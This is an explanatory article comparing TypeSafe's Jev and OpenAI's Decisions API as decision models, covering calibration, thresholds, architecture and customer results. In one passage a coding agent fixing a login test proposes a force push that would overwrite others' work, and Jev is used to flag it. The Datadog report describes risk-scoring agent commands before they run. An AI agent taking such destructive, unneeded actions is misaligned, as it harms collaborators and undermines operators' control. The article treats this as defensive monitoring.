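# OpenAI's Decisions API and TypeSafe's Jev: competition in decision models, September to December 2026

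## What a decision model does

A decision model is an AI model that answers closed questions about a text or an image. A developer writes the question and lists the permitted answers, and the model returns one of them with a probability or confidence figure, but no prose. The startup TypeSafe launched a decision model named Jev in September 2026, and OpenAI released a rival service, the Decisions API, over the following weeks. TypeSafe calls this kind of model a "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, the software developer Willison (2026) preferred the plainer "decision model". Researchers often write "typed decision model", because the developer fixes the form of the answer in advance.

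Suppose a customer of an online shop writes "I was charged twice", and the shop's software has to send the message to billing, technical support or shipping.

With a text-generating model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the software sends the message along with a prompt such as "Which team should handle this? Reply with billing, technical support or shipping." The request goes through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another's service. The model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word, and each one requires another pass through the model. The reply might be "billing", but it might also be "Billing team" or two sentences on why a double charge is a payment matter. So the shop needs code that parses the reply by searching for a team's name and handles replies that don't contain one.

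The software sends a decision model the message as context, followed by the question and the three allowed answers, each with an optional short definition. The reply might be billing 0.96, technical support 0.02, shipping 0.02. Because the request fixes the set of possible answers, code can read the reply without error handling, as *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, found no invalid answers in 23,703 calls. A valid answer can still be wrong. A message about a forgotten password would go to one of the three teams unless the developer had added a fourth option, such as "other".

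The two approaches also differ in latency, the time between sending a request and receiving the answer. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on a website devoted to the model, shows Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Jev answering four questions about a ticket on failed payouts. Gemini took 1.38 seconds to write its reply and Jev took 0.45 seconds. Their answers agreed on all four questions. This is one recording of one ticket, so it is poor evidence of how large the difference usually is.

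A decision model can handle options that did not appear in its training. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) describes the general form, in which a function takes the context, the question and the text of one option and produces a score for that option. The same function scores every option, so the list can have any length. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In the ticket example, scores of 5, 1 and 1 become 148.4, 2.7 and 2.7, which give probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

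### The three question types

Jev and the Decisions API accept the same three types of question, as Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, noted when OpenAI's service opened.

| Type | Example for the ticket | What the developer supplies | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | Is the customer asking for a refund? | The condition to check | The probability that it holds |
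| Choice question | Which team should handle this? | A list of options | One option, usually with a probability for each |
| Score question | How annoyed is the customer? | Ordered levels, each with a description | A position on the scale |

TypeSafe calls the yes/no question a "noul", and OpenAI calls it a "predicate". "Noul" is short for Bernoulli, as in the Bernoulli distribution, the probability distribution of a single yes/no event.

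Jev answers a score question with the average of the levels, weighted by probability, which may fall between two levels. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) gives a sample reply in which the levels run from 0 to 2, with probability 0.1 on level 1 and 0.9 on level 2, so the score is 1.9. Different sets of probabilities can produce the same score. For example, a model that splits its probability evenly between "calm" and "furious" would return the same score as one that puts all of it on the level halfway between them.

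A single request can ask many questions about the same text, and the model answers each without seeing its answers to the others. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first 28 papers on the subject, describes a test on contracts in which asking for 17 labels at once instead of one raised Jev's median latency only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds. Network overhead may partly explain why the increase was so small.

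### What developers used before

The older tool for the job is a trained classifier. A team collects a few thousand past tickets, labels each with the right department and trains a small model on them. The classifier is cheap and often accurate, but its categories are fixed during training, so adding a department requires labeling more tickets and retraining the model. *Typed Probabilistic Decisions in Java with Decision Models and Spring AI* (Vitale, 2026) recounts how chat models removed the need for this labeling and training by letting developers describe the categories in a prompt.

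Constrained decoding forces a text model into a fixed output format by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. This solves the parsing problem, but the model still generates its answer token by token, and the format alone does not provide a trustworthy probability. A developer can ask the model to state one, but Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, objects that "90% confident" is just more generated text and does not establish a 90% chance of being right. The objection holds in principle but somewhat less well in practice. Ibrahim and Zaki compared Jev's probabilities with the written confidence of 19 text models. Jev's were better than those of 16, but three frontier models from a single vendor had a lower median calibration error than Jev.

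The other refinement uses the model's token probabilities instead of a written answer. Before a text model emits a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could emit, and a program can read the probabilities for "billing", "technical" and "shipping". These three rarely add up to one. The model might put 0.48 on "billing", 0.01 on each of the other two and the remaining 0.50 on openings such as "This" or "The". Rescaling the three to add up to one gives 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Tang and Zheng list the known weaknesses of this method: the probabilities can shift with the wording and order of the labels, and the most likely first token can differ from the answer the model would have gone on to write.

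A decision model is closely related to this last method and has so far shown little improvement in accuracy. Tang and Zheng cite an experiment by Yu and Yao in which a dedicated decision output and ordinary token probabilities both reached an average accuracy of 0.761 with the same underlying model, data and training budget. The question remains open because 21 of the 27 early papers that evaluated a model did not run that comparison. The newer products clearly differ in packaging. They let the developer change the options with every call, guarantee the form of the answer, accept many questions per request, and return a probability meant for direct use by software.

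### Calibration and thresholds

How far software can rely on that probability depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probability and actual frequency. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) explains that if a model is calibrated, about 70% of the emails it gives a spam probability of 0.7 should turn out to be spam. Calibration can only be checked across many answers, because a single ticket given a 0.96 probability of belonging to billing either belongs there or doesn't.

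Calibration matters because developers set a threshold, the probability above which software acts without asking a person. Suppose a wrong automatic answer costs the shop $20, in a delayed refund and an angry customer, and a human check costs $1 and always finds the right team. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it costs $20 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than $1 when *p* is above 95%. The threshold is 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of an error), so it would be 80% if an error cost $5 and 99% if it cost $100. Brom proves that for a calibrated model, no other rule based on the stated probability alone has a lower expected cost.

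Suppose the model answers 1,000 tickets with exactly 95% confidence. If it is calibrated, it gets 50 wrong. Those errors cost $1,000, the same as checking all 1,000 tickets by hand, so the shop neither gains nor loses by relying on the model. If the model is right only 85% of the time, it makes 150 errors, which cost $3,000. The software takes the same action in both cases because the stated confidence is the same.

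Measurements on Jev show a gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, and the direction of the gap varies. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), Jev sorted messages into 77 categories. It was right 79.5% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 88.1%. Answers between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time, and answers at 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time. The poor accuracy in the middle range doesn't harm the imaginary shop, because those tickets fall below its threshold and go to a person anyway, but errors at the top of the scale do matter. A thousand answers at 1.0 would contain 25 errors, which would cost $500. Checking all thousand would cost $1,000, so automation would still pay. If each error cost $100, the same 25 errors would cost $2,500, and the shop couldn't avoid them by raising its threshold, because 1.0 is the highest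 confidence Jev gives.

Islam also cites an audit by Rafe and Das in which Jev's probabilities for Texas police crash reports were instead too cautious. Molas argues that no vendor can rule out such differences in advance. Two companies may define spam identically but receive very different mail. The model gives the same message the same probability at both companies, so it can be calibrated for one and not the other. This argument seems right, and it makes a general claim of calibration hard to interpret without knowing what data it is based on.

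Training can still push a model toward stating probabilities that match how often it is right. One method penalizes the model by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers of some kind are right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.25 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.7, the lowest possible. Brom cautions that this is a property of the training objective and does not guarantee the same result on new data.

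Developers usually address this by labelling some of their own cases. Islam used 50 labelled messages to fit a "temperature", a single correction that sharpens or flattens all the probabilities together. The typical gap between stated and actual accuracy on other messages fell from 9.2 to 5.9 percentage points, and using 400 labels reduced it only to 5.8. A team can also leave the probabilities unchanged and find the threshold above which its own labelled answers were accurate enough. This is easy to get wrong with a small sample. Brom found that choosing the lowest threshold that met the accuracy target on the sample failed in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a statistical procedure that leaves a margin for chance failed in none. For a 95% target, one cautious rule of this kind requires at least 58 answers above the threshold, all correct, before the software can act alone. A threshold chosen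 for one language may also fail in others. One set for Jev on English requests met a 95% target in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

For choice questions, Jev returns a confidence figure that differs from the probabilities beside it. According to Brom, Jev multiplies the top probability by the number of options, subtracts one, and divides the result by the number of options less one. An even split therefore gives 0 and certainty gives 1. For the ticket, a probability of 0.96 becomes a confidence of 0.94. If a developer worked out a probability threshold of 0.95 but applied it to the confidence field, this ticket would go to a person unnecessarily. The equivalent confidence threshold is 0.925.

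The model gives little help to the person who checks tickets below the threshold, because it doesn't explain its decisions. If Jev marks a message as spam, for example, its reply doesn't show which words led to that result. Willison, writing about Jev, called this lack of explanation a step back even from chat models, which do give reasons, though unreliable ones.

### Four dates in 2026

- 15 September: TypeSafe releases Jev in early access. The announcement by its founder, Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, bears the previous day's date.
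- 29 September: OpenAI announces the Decisions API at DevDay, its conference for developers.
- 6 October: OpenAI opens the service in public beta, a release that any developer can try.
- 22 October: OpenAI makes it generally available, meaning that the company now supports it for production use, and publishes OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026).

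## TypeSafe's Jev

Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded TypeSafe, a San Francisco company, in 2024 and worked out of public view for about two years before releasing Jev. TypeSafe's *Platform Engineer*, a pre-launch job advertisement, describes a small team from OpenAI, Google Brain and FAIR, Meta's AI research group. Jev is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The company presumably expects demand for decisions to grow in the same way as they become cheaper.

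Almeida previously worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), InstructGPT and GPT-4. In RLHF, people compare several replies to the same prompt, and researchers use the comparisons to train a second model to predict which reply a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher with the second model. OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT follow instructions, and used much the same method for ChatGPT later in 2022.

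Accounts of Almeida's part in this vary. *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* (Daws, 2026) calls him a co-inventor of ChatGPT. *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) also credits him with co-inventing RLHF, which overstates his role, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the method in 2017. In his launch post, Almeida says only that he helped build the methods that made language models good at following instructions, and that this work became the research behind ChatGPT.

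### A request and its reply

A request to Jev contains a "state" and one or more questions about it. The state is the information Jev should base its answers on, either plain text or structured data such as the fields of a web form. TypeSafe's quick-start guide uses a support message as its example, which the unofficial Japanese guide *Jev 図解ガイド* reproduces. In the message, a customer says they have spent three days trying to connect an account with Stripe, a payments company. They are losing sales and want help as soon as possible.

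The developer gives each question a name, a type and an instruction in ordinary language. A choice question also needs its options, and a score question needs a description of each level. An instruction can refer to one field of the state by name. For example, Copes takes a form filled in by a would-be sponsor and asks whether its `description` field contains a request to sponsor the newsletter. Jev returns each answer under its question's name, along with the exact model version and the number of tokens.

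For the Stripe message, the reply contains these answers:

| Question | Type | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this? | Choice | Technical (probability 0.840; billing 0.159, sales 0.001) | 0.596 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Score | 1.035, where 0 is calm, 1 is unhappy but polite and 2 is furious | 0.842 |
| Does the message express urgency? | Yes/no | 0.999 | None |

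Developers need to distinguish probability from confidence. In the first row, Jev gives the technical team a probability of 0.840 but reports a confidence of only 0.596. The probability is for one option, while the confidence measures how far the whole set of probabilities is from an even split.

Brom's formula for confidence, which uses only the top probability, would give 0.76 instead of this figure. A formula that uses all three probabilities does fit. The squares of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 add up to 0.731. Multiplying that sum by the number of options, subtracting one, and dividing the result by the number of options less one gives 0.596. TypeSafe may have changed its calculation between versions, or the match may be a coincidence.

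The difference matters to anyone who sets a threshold on the confidence field. For the double-charge ticket, with probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, Brom's formula gives a confidence of 0.94 and the sum of squares gives 0.88. A shop with a confidence threshold of 0.925 would automate that ticket under Brom's formula but send it to a person under the sum of squares. It is safer to apply the threshold to the probability itself, or to choose a confidence threshold using labeled cases and skip the conversion.

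In the post, Almeida promises a confidence score with every answer, but *Introduction*, the first page of TypeSafe's documentation, lists one only for choice and score questions. Yes/no questions hardly need one, since a probability near 0 or 1 already indicates a firm answer and one near 0.5 an unsure answer. Confidence is useful for score questions because a split between "calm" and "furious" would also average about 1, but with low confidence. A confidence of 0.842 means that Jev has put most of its probability on a single level.

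Jev accepts up to 255 options in a choice question and between two and ten levels in a score question. At launch, the state and the longest question together were limited to 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 English words, and a whole request was limited to 64,000 tokens. Customers cannot fine-tune the model on their own examples. Botmonster Tech notes that every account uses the same weights, so a developer can influence the answers only through the state and the wording of the questions.

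The state can also be data from a program. In one TypeSafe demonstration, the 1993 shooting game Doom supplies enemy positions, health and ammunition as structured text about ten times a second, and Jev picks the next control action each time.

### Splitting a judgment into questions

Because Jev answers every question in isolation, the developer decides how to combine the answers. TypeSafe recommends asking questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds and breaking up anything harder. In its example, a developer rating a startup pitch asks separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then uses a formula to combine the three scores into an overall rating. If feasibility later becomes more important, the developer can change one number in the formula without changing the questions.

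In one request recorded on Jevals, Jev's answers to the smaller yes/no questions were more informative than its answer about what should happen. A coding agent, an AI program that edits software, was fixing a failing login test and proposed a "force push", a command that replaces the shared copy of the code with the agent's own. Asked what should happen, Jev gave 0.50 to asking a person and 0.49 to blocking the command. In the separate yes/no questions, it put the probability that the command could overwrite other people's work at 0.91, and the probability that the task needed it at 0.23. A developer could block this command with a rule against any command that is probably destructive and probably unnecessary.

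Multiplying two probabilities gives the chance that both properties hold only if the properties are independent. Multiplying the 0.77 chance that the command is unnecessary by the 0.91 chance that it is destructive gives 0.70 for "destructive and unnecessary", but commands that destroy other people's work may well be unnecessary more often than others. If both probabilities are accurate, the true figure is between 0.68 and 0.77. The range is small because both probabilities are high. For two probabilities of 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Where the combination matters, it may be better to ask about it directly as another question in the same request.

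### Training and architecture

Almeida attributes Jev's performance to a new model architecture, a sampler that produces all the answers in parallel, and a training method he calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD).

Almeida's argument for RLCD is partly an argument against his earlier work. According to *Quantized AI 26/08* (Hahnekamp, 2026), he told a developers' conference before Jev's launch that training language models to please people does not necessarily make them reliable at automation. Someone rating replies might prefer one that apologizes to an angry customer and explains the refund policy. But the shop's software only has to determine whether the customer asked for a refund, and a pleasant reply doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

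This is a fair point about RLHF, but a weaker one about current language models in general. Their makers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer without relying on human taste, for example by running the code that the model wrote. Almeida replies that this works where checking is easy and automatic, as with mathematical proofs, and that most business decisions aren't like that. Even so, a company with correctly labeled tickets could automatically check a model's choice of team. By his description, RLCD differs because it trains the probability as well as the choice.

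Calibration alone would be a poor training goal. Suppose 30% of a company's email is spam. A model that gives every message a spam probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter. Another model gives 0.9 to a quarter of the messages and 0.1 to the rest, and both figures are accurate. It is no better calibrated than the first, but it finds most of the spam. The squared penalty is lower for the second model, averaging 0.09 against 0.21 for the first. RLCD may use a penalty like this, but outsiders don't know. Two weeks after the launch, Raschka (2026) called his own account of Jev's methodology in *Language Models for Text Classification* an educated guess.

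Almeida's post also explains "calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do, as meaning that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. A model can meet that standard and still overstate every probability, as Jev roughly did in Islam's test on banking messages. The looser property is enough for sorting tickets so that staff check the doubtful ones first, but a threshold calculated from the cost of an error requires calibration in the statisticians' stricter sense.

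His claim that Jev "can't hallucinate" is true in the sense that Jev cannot return an option the developer didn't list. But hallucination usually means stating something false with confidence, and Jev can do the equivalent by putting nearly all its probability on the wrong option, as it sometimes did in Islam's test.

### What TypeSafe has not published

Botmonster Tech reported that, as of 20 September, TypeSafe had published no weights, public benchmark scores or model card for Jev. AI companies often publish model cards, which describe a model's training, intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. On 19 September, paddo (2026) had pointed out in *The Thirty-Cent Judge* that TypeSafe had not published a calibration curve either. Such a curve plots stated probability against actual frequency, and is the obvious evidence for a model marketed on its calibrated probabilities.

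The tests TypeSafe did release at launch measured agreement with other models, not correctness, a limitation paddo also noticed. TypeSafe disclosed this, and also that its own staff had written the test workflows. The reference answers were an average of two large models' answers, so Jev loses marks when it is right and the large models are wrong, and gains marks when it shares their mistakes.

TypeSafe became somewhat more open in October. *Jev*, its announcement of version 1.14.0, included charts of scores from the company's internal tests. The charts compare Jev only with open-weight models, because TypeSafe guards its test questions closely and distrusts the data policies of the companies that run closed models. TypeSafe warned that the tests probably favor its own model and told developers to trust their own tests more.

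There is a reasonable case for keeping test questions secret, because public questions can end up in training data, and a high score then proves little. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the company from repeating the measurement. TypeSafe could still produce the missing calibration curve from a public dataset without revealing its own questions. Islam measured calibration this way with about nine cents' worth of calls to Jev.

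The October announcement included neither weights nor a model card, and as of early December there is no sign that TypeSafe has released either.

### Questions to leave to ordinary code

TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech's summary. In the company's own launch tests, the model did worst on processing invoices. A likely reason is that Jev processes each question only once, according to Jevals. It writes no text, so it cannot write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, as a text-generating model can.

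A shop might give refunds within 30 days, and a customer who bought a lamp on 3 September might write on 8 October to say that it flickers and she wants her money back. "Is this customer entitled to a refund?" is a bad question for Jev because answering it requires calculating the days between two dates and comparing the result with 30. A better question is "Is the customer asking for a refund?" Ordinary code can then take the purchase date from the order records, find that 35 days have passed and apply the policy. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a page about Almeida's conference talk, gives a similar example from Allie Laabs of TypeSafe, in which Jev estimates whether a customer wants a refund while code checks eligibility and enforces the refund limit.

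This division is harder if the purchase date appears only in the customer's message. Jev can't copy it out, since it generates no text. One workaround is to have code find every date in the message and offer them to Jev as options in a choice question, along with "none of these".

Developers can also make counting manageable by splitting it into separate questions. To find out how many of ten reviews complain about late delivery, the program can ask Jev the same yes/no question about each review and add up the answers. Suppose Jev gives four reviews a probability of 0.9 and six a probability of 0.1. Counting the answers above 0.5 gives 4, and adding all the probabilities gives 4.2. If Jev is calibrated on reviews of this kind, the sum of the probabilities is right on average over many batches. Unlike multiplying probabilities, adding them doesn't require the answers to be independent. But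 if Jev consistently overestimates the probability that a review complains about late delivery, the errors accumulate, and a count over thousands of reviews could be far off.

### Is Jev just a classifier?

Soon after the launch, skeptics objected that TypeSafe had given a new name to classification, the task of assigning a text to one of several categories, which programmers have done for decades. Molas reports that many people on Twitter dismissed Jev as "just a fine-tuned BERT". BERT is a small language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuning it on labeled examples became a standard way to build a classifier.

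Molas answers that a fine-tuned BERT, like other trained classifiers, needs labeled data and works for only one task. He calls Jev a "universal classifier" because it gives reasonable results on any classification problem without such data. The shop from the earlier example could ask Jev a new question about its old tickets without retraining it.

This is a good reply to the comparison with BERT, but it doesn't make Jev a new kind of model. Zero-shot classifiers, which sort text into any categories a user describes, were available for download by 2020. Jevals, a site otherwise favorable to Jev, concedes that the model does zero-shot classification. So the objection is right about the task, but it leaves out how well and how cheaply Jev does it, and whether a developer can use it without knowing machine learning.

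Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, changed his mind for roughly these reasons. He first thought he could easily build Jev himself, but after a few days with it, he found that it worked better than he had expected. He concluded that Jev is essentially a text classifier, but not "just" one. For a narrow, well-defined problem, he thinks it probably won't beat a classifier built for that purpose on accuracy, speed or cost. The latest large language models can do everything Jev does and much more, but they are slower and more expensive. He sees Jev's advantage between the two, where there are many different questions, each too small to justify its own model.

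A bank that has sorted the same messages into the same categories for ten years has plenty of labels and little reason to switch to Jev. A team with a new question every week has more to gain, but without any labels it can't check Jev's answers. Labeling a few dozen cases for that purpose takes far less work than labeling enough to train a classifier.

### Changes since October

On 9 October TypeSafe (2026) announced that it would build more "machine-native" models and add the features that large companies had requested. The same month it released version 1.14.0 of Jev, which it described as a set of small improvements to everything. It expected the largest gain in languages other than English. A threshold chosen on English requests had often failed in those languages, so Jev had room to improve there.

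The new experimental features were a bigger change. A developer turns them on by adding a line marked "danger zone" to the request, and TypeSafe does not vouch for them in production software.

The first lets Jev read images. Developers can put them in the state, the instructions or the option descriptions, so they could ask Jev to compare a customer's photograph with a picture of an undamaged lamp. TypeSafe revealed that the earlier version, 1.13.0, could already read images, although outside guides had described Jev as text-only. It warned that Jev, like other models, is less accurate on images than on text.

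The second raises the limit on input length. Here too, Jev could already handle more than TypeSafe allowed. The company had set the limit low because Jev becomes less reliable as the text gets longer, and because a tight limit pushes developers toward short, focused inputs.

The third, which works only with version 1.14.0, is a new type of question called a "box". Jev answers it with the coordinates of a single rectangle, such as one around the crack in a photographed lamp. This goes beyond what a decision model normally does, since the developer doesn't list the possible answers. The form of the answer is still fixed, so software can use it without parsing text.

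TypeSafe also added a setting that lets developers share their queries to help it find mistakes. The company says it will not train on these queries.

Developers who rely on thresholds have some work to do when a new version is released. A program can request either a specific version of Jev or `jev-latest`, which TypeSafe said it would point to 1.14.0 one week after the release. A program that requests `jev-latest` would then switch models without any change to its code, but would still use a threshold chosen for 1.13.0. The new model may assign different probabilities to the same tickets, even if it is more accurate overall. A cautious team would request 1.13.0 by number, run its labeled cases through 1.14.0, and switch after choosing a new threshold. TypeSafe intends to give 60 days' notice before formally deprecating 1.13.0, but only 30 days' notice before deprecating 1.14.0.

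## OpenAI's Decisions API

OpenAI announced the Decisions API on 29 September 2026, two weeks after TypeSafe released Jev. The API was one of more than 20 products and features the company presented at DevDay. Shipper (2026) reviewed the event for the newsletter Every in *Vibe Check*, where he picked out the five announcements he thought mattered and wrote that the Decisions API could be the biggest.

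OpenAI was only previewing the Decisions API that day, and most developers could not use it yet. At least some outsiders had early access, since Every had already tested it. The public beta opened it to other developers on 6 October. On the same day, Willison released a plugin for sending questions to the service from a command line. He had asked GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, to read the new documentation and write the code, using his existing Jev plugin as a pattern.

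The beta lasted 16 days, until OpenAI opened the service to all its customers on 22 October. The full release made little difference to developers already experimenting with the service, but many companies won't build a product for their own customers on a beta, because the vendor may still change or withdraw it.

### A request to /v1/decisions

A program uses the service by sending a request to `/v1/decisions` on OpenAI's servers. The request names the model, `gpt-6-luna`, and asks questions. Ganglani (2026), in *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial [2026]*, lists three types of question: predicate, choice and score. The developer also supplies the context, which can include images, and the allowed answers.

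Suppose a customer of the online shop sends a photograph of a lamp with the message "This is how it arrived. I'd like my money back." The shop could put the photograph and the message in the context and ask three questions:

- The predicate, or yes/no question, could be "Does the photograph show a damaged lamp?" The service returns the probability that the condition holds.
- A choice question could ask which team should handle the message, with billing, technical support and shipping as the options. The service returns one of the three.
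- A score question could ask how bad the damage is. The developer describes the levels in order, perhaps "no visible damage", "scratched but usable" and "unusable", and the service rates the photograph against them.

Willison published an example of the first type. He sent a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether it contained any mammals. The reply consisted of a `type` of "predicate", a `name` of "evaluation" and a `probability` of 0.0. A program can use `type` to determine how to read the answer and presumably uses `name` to match the answer to its question, which is necessary when it sends hundreds of questions at once.

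A probability of exactly zero would mean the model could not be wrong, so 0.0 is probably a very small number after rounding. The rounding hardly matters for the lamp, since the shop would treat 0.0 and 0.001 alike, but it could matter in a search for something rare. For example, a marketplace might check a million photographs for banned goods and want its staff to inspect the 500 most suspicious. If nearly all the photographs come back as 0.0, the software may not be able to rank them.

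*OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (杨, 2026) reports that the API's reply to a choice question includes a confidence figure along with the selected answer. The two companies' confidence figures may not mean the same thing, so a developer moving from Jev needs to retest thresholds on labeled cases. The questions should need little rewriting because the question types match.

OpenAI has several uses in mind for the service. A support desk could use it to determine a ticket's topic, priority and team. A content moderator could use it to choose between allowing a post, limiting its reach and sending it to a person. In software built around an AI agent, it could pick the agent's next tool. It could also assist a "rules engine", ordinary code that applies a company's written policies. For example, a shop's policy might be to refund any lamp that arrives damaged, but ordinary code can't tell whether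 a lamp in a photograph is damaged. The service would estimate whether it is, and the rules engine would still make the final decision.

### An existing model without special training

OpenAI's Decisions API uses GPT-6 Luna, a small, low-cost model that OpenAI already offered, rather than a purpose-built model like Jev. Nikunj Handa, who is in charge of OpenAI's API products, said his team had changed how it runs Luna so that it would respond faster and cost less, according to 智东西's *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. In a video introducing the service, Handa added that OpenAI might later train a model specifically for decision tasks but for now relied mainly on adapting Luna, which could include a little extra training.

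Handa named speed as the biggest improvement. Some tasks that had taken between one and three seconds now took 100, 120 or 180 milliseconds.

The most likely explanation is that Luna no longer has to write its reply token by token. If reading a support ticket takes 100 milliseconds and writing each token takes 10, a 90-token reply, mostly reasoning before the answer, takes one second in total. The service could instead take the probabilities of the allowed answers as soon as Luna has read the ticket, which would give a result after 100 milliseconds.

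OpenAI advertises the service as up to ten times faster than using Luna through the Responses API, its general-purpose service for generating text. Both services use Luna, so the speedup must come from how OpenAI runs the model. The speedup therefore depends on how much Luna would otherwise have written. A developer who had already told Luna to reply with a single word, without reasoning first, would probably see a much smaller speedup.

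If this explanation is right, the Decisions API probably shares Jev's weakness at counting, dates and arithmetic.

Almeida says TypeSafe trained Jev to produce accurate probabilities. Going by Handa's account, Luna received no such training for this service. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after its initial training, but became less so after the further training that made it a useful assistant. Luna may have the same problem unless OpenAI corrects for it.

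Three ordinary text models did better than Jev in Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison, so special training isn't the only way to get good probabilities. Handa says Luna's confidence is well calibrated on images in particular, and he considers image classification a likely advantage for OpenAI. He is describing his own product, but any developer with a few hundred labeled photographs can check the claim.

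### Features added by general availability

OpenAI kept changing the service during the beta. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of the announcement, lists six main additions: prompt caching, native JSON input, images inside questions, a limit of 400 questions per request instead of 200, integration with the voice model GPT-Live, and processing in the United States and the European Union.

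Prompt caching lets the service reuse its work on text that many requests share. The shop might send its 3,000-token refund policy with every ticket, along with 200 tokens for the ticket and the questions. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached tokens, so once the policy is cached, the shop pays for the equivalent of 500 tokens per ticket instead of 3,200.

JSON is a format that programs use to exchange structured data, in which each value has a label, such as "order number" or "delivery date". With native JSON input, a developer can pass an order record to the service unchanged. Jev accepted structured data from the start, before OpenAI's service did.

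During the beta, developers could put images only in the context, but they can now put them in the question as well. For example, a retailer could include its logo in a question asking whether that logo appears on the parcel in a customer's photograph. TypeSafe had added the same feature to Jev eight days earlier, though only as an experiment. Within six weeks of Jev's launch, each company had added something that the other already offered.

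The higher limit on questions mostly helps with long checklists. A company that tests every advertisement against 300 rules can now do so in one request.

The GPT-Live integration is for apps that hold spoken conversations. While GPT-Live talks to the user, the app also has to decide what to do next, such as whether a language learner's last sentence was good enough to move on to the next exercise. A text model could make that judgment, but a delay of a second or more is awkward mid-conversation.

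Regional processing matters to companies whose contracts or regulators restrict where they may send personal data. OpenAI also offers eligible customers zero data retention. It has added computing capacity in several parts of Asia, which should shorten waiting times there, because a request's trip across the Pacific and back can take as long as the model takes to answer.

Handa expects further uses if the service gets faster. He suggested that with a response time of about 60 milliseconds, developers might call it on every frame of a video. A program that waited for each answer before sending the next frame would still be too slow, because it could handle only about 17 frames a second and films usually run at 24. It would have to send several frames at once and accept answers that arrive a frame or two late.

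### Five customer reports

OpenAI published results from five customers with the announcement. The comparisons differ a lot:

| Customer | Task | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box (document management) | Choosing the next step for a business document | About 5x faster, same accuracy, on 30 certificates of insurance | The Responses API |
| Datadog (software monitoring) | Scoring the risk of an AI agent's commands before they run | 40x faster p95 latency, comparable accuracy | Available frontier models |
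| Ramp (company spending) | Matching AI costs to the work that caused them | 4x faster and 30% cheaper, no loss of accuracy | GPT-6 Luna |
| Sierra (customer-service agents) | Not specified | p95 latency under 280 milliseconds, about 3x faster, 90% lower cost per call, no drop in customer outcomes | Its previous approach |
| Speak (language learning) | Choosing the next action in a spoken lesson | Delay down from 1.4 to 0.13 seconds | Not specified |

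Only Box gave the size of its sample.

Ramp's figure is the most useful of the five for judging the service itself, because Ramp used the same model before and after. Its fourfold gain is well short of the advertised maximum of tenfold. Datadog's much larger figure comes from a comparison with frontier models, the most capable available, which are usually larger and slower than Luna. If the Decisions API were ten times faster than ordinary Luna on Datadog's task, switching from the frontier models to ordinary Luna would by itself have made the check four times faster, and the new service would account for only the remaining factor of ten.

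The result is still valuable to Datadog. Its agent repairs faulty systems without waiting for a person, with a risk check before each command. p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, is a sensible measure here because one slow check delays the whole repair. If the frontier model's p95 latency was eight seconds, for example, the new figure would be 0.2 seconds. A team might include a check that fast but leave out one that takes eight seconds.

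Thirty certificates are probably enough to detect a fivefold difference in speed, but too few to show that two services are equally accurate. If one service is right 95% of the time and the other 90%, the second makes on average only 1.5 more mistakes in 30 cases, so the two could easily get the same score. Box sends cases with lower confidence to human reviewers, but this reduces the risk of mistakes only if the wrong answers tend to have low confidence.

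Datadog needs to know what share of dangerous commands the service catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, so "comparable accuracy" may not be the right measure. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a system that approves everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the dangerous commands.

Sierra looked at what happened to its customers instead of checking answers one by one. This is closer to what a business cares about, since some wrong answers do no harm and others lose a sale. But "previous approach" could mean anything from a large frontier model to a chain of several calls, so readers can't tell how much of the 90% saving another company should expect. Speak's figures imply a 91% reduction in delay, or nearly elevenfold. They don't measure whether the quicker replies moved lessons in the right direction, and replies that didn't would be of little use to learners.

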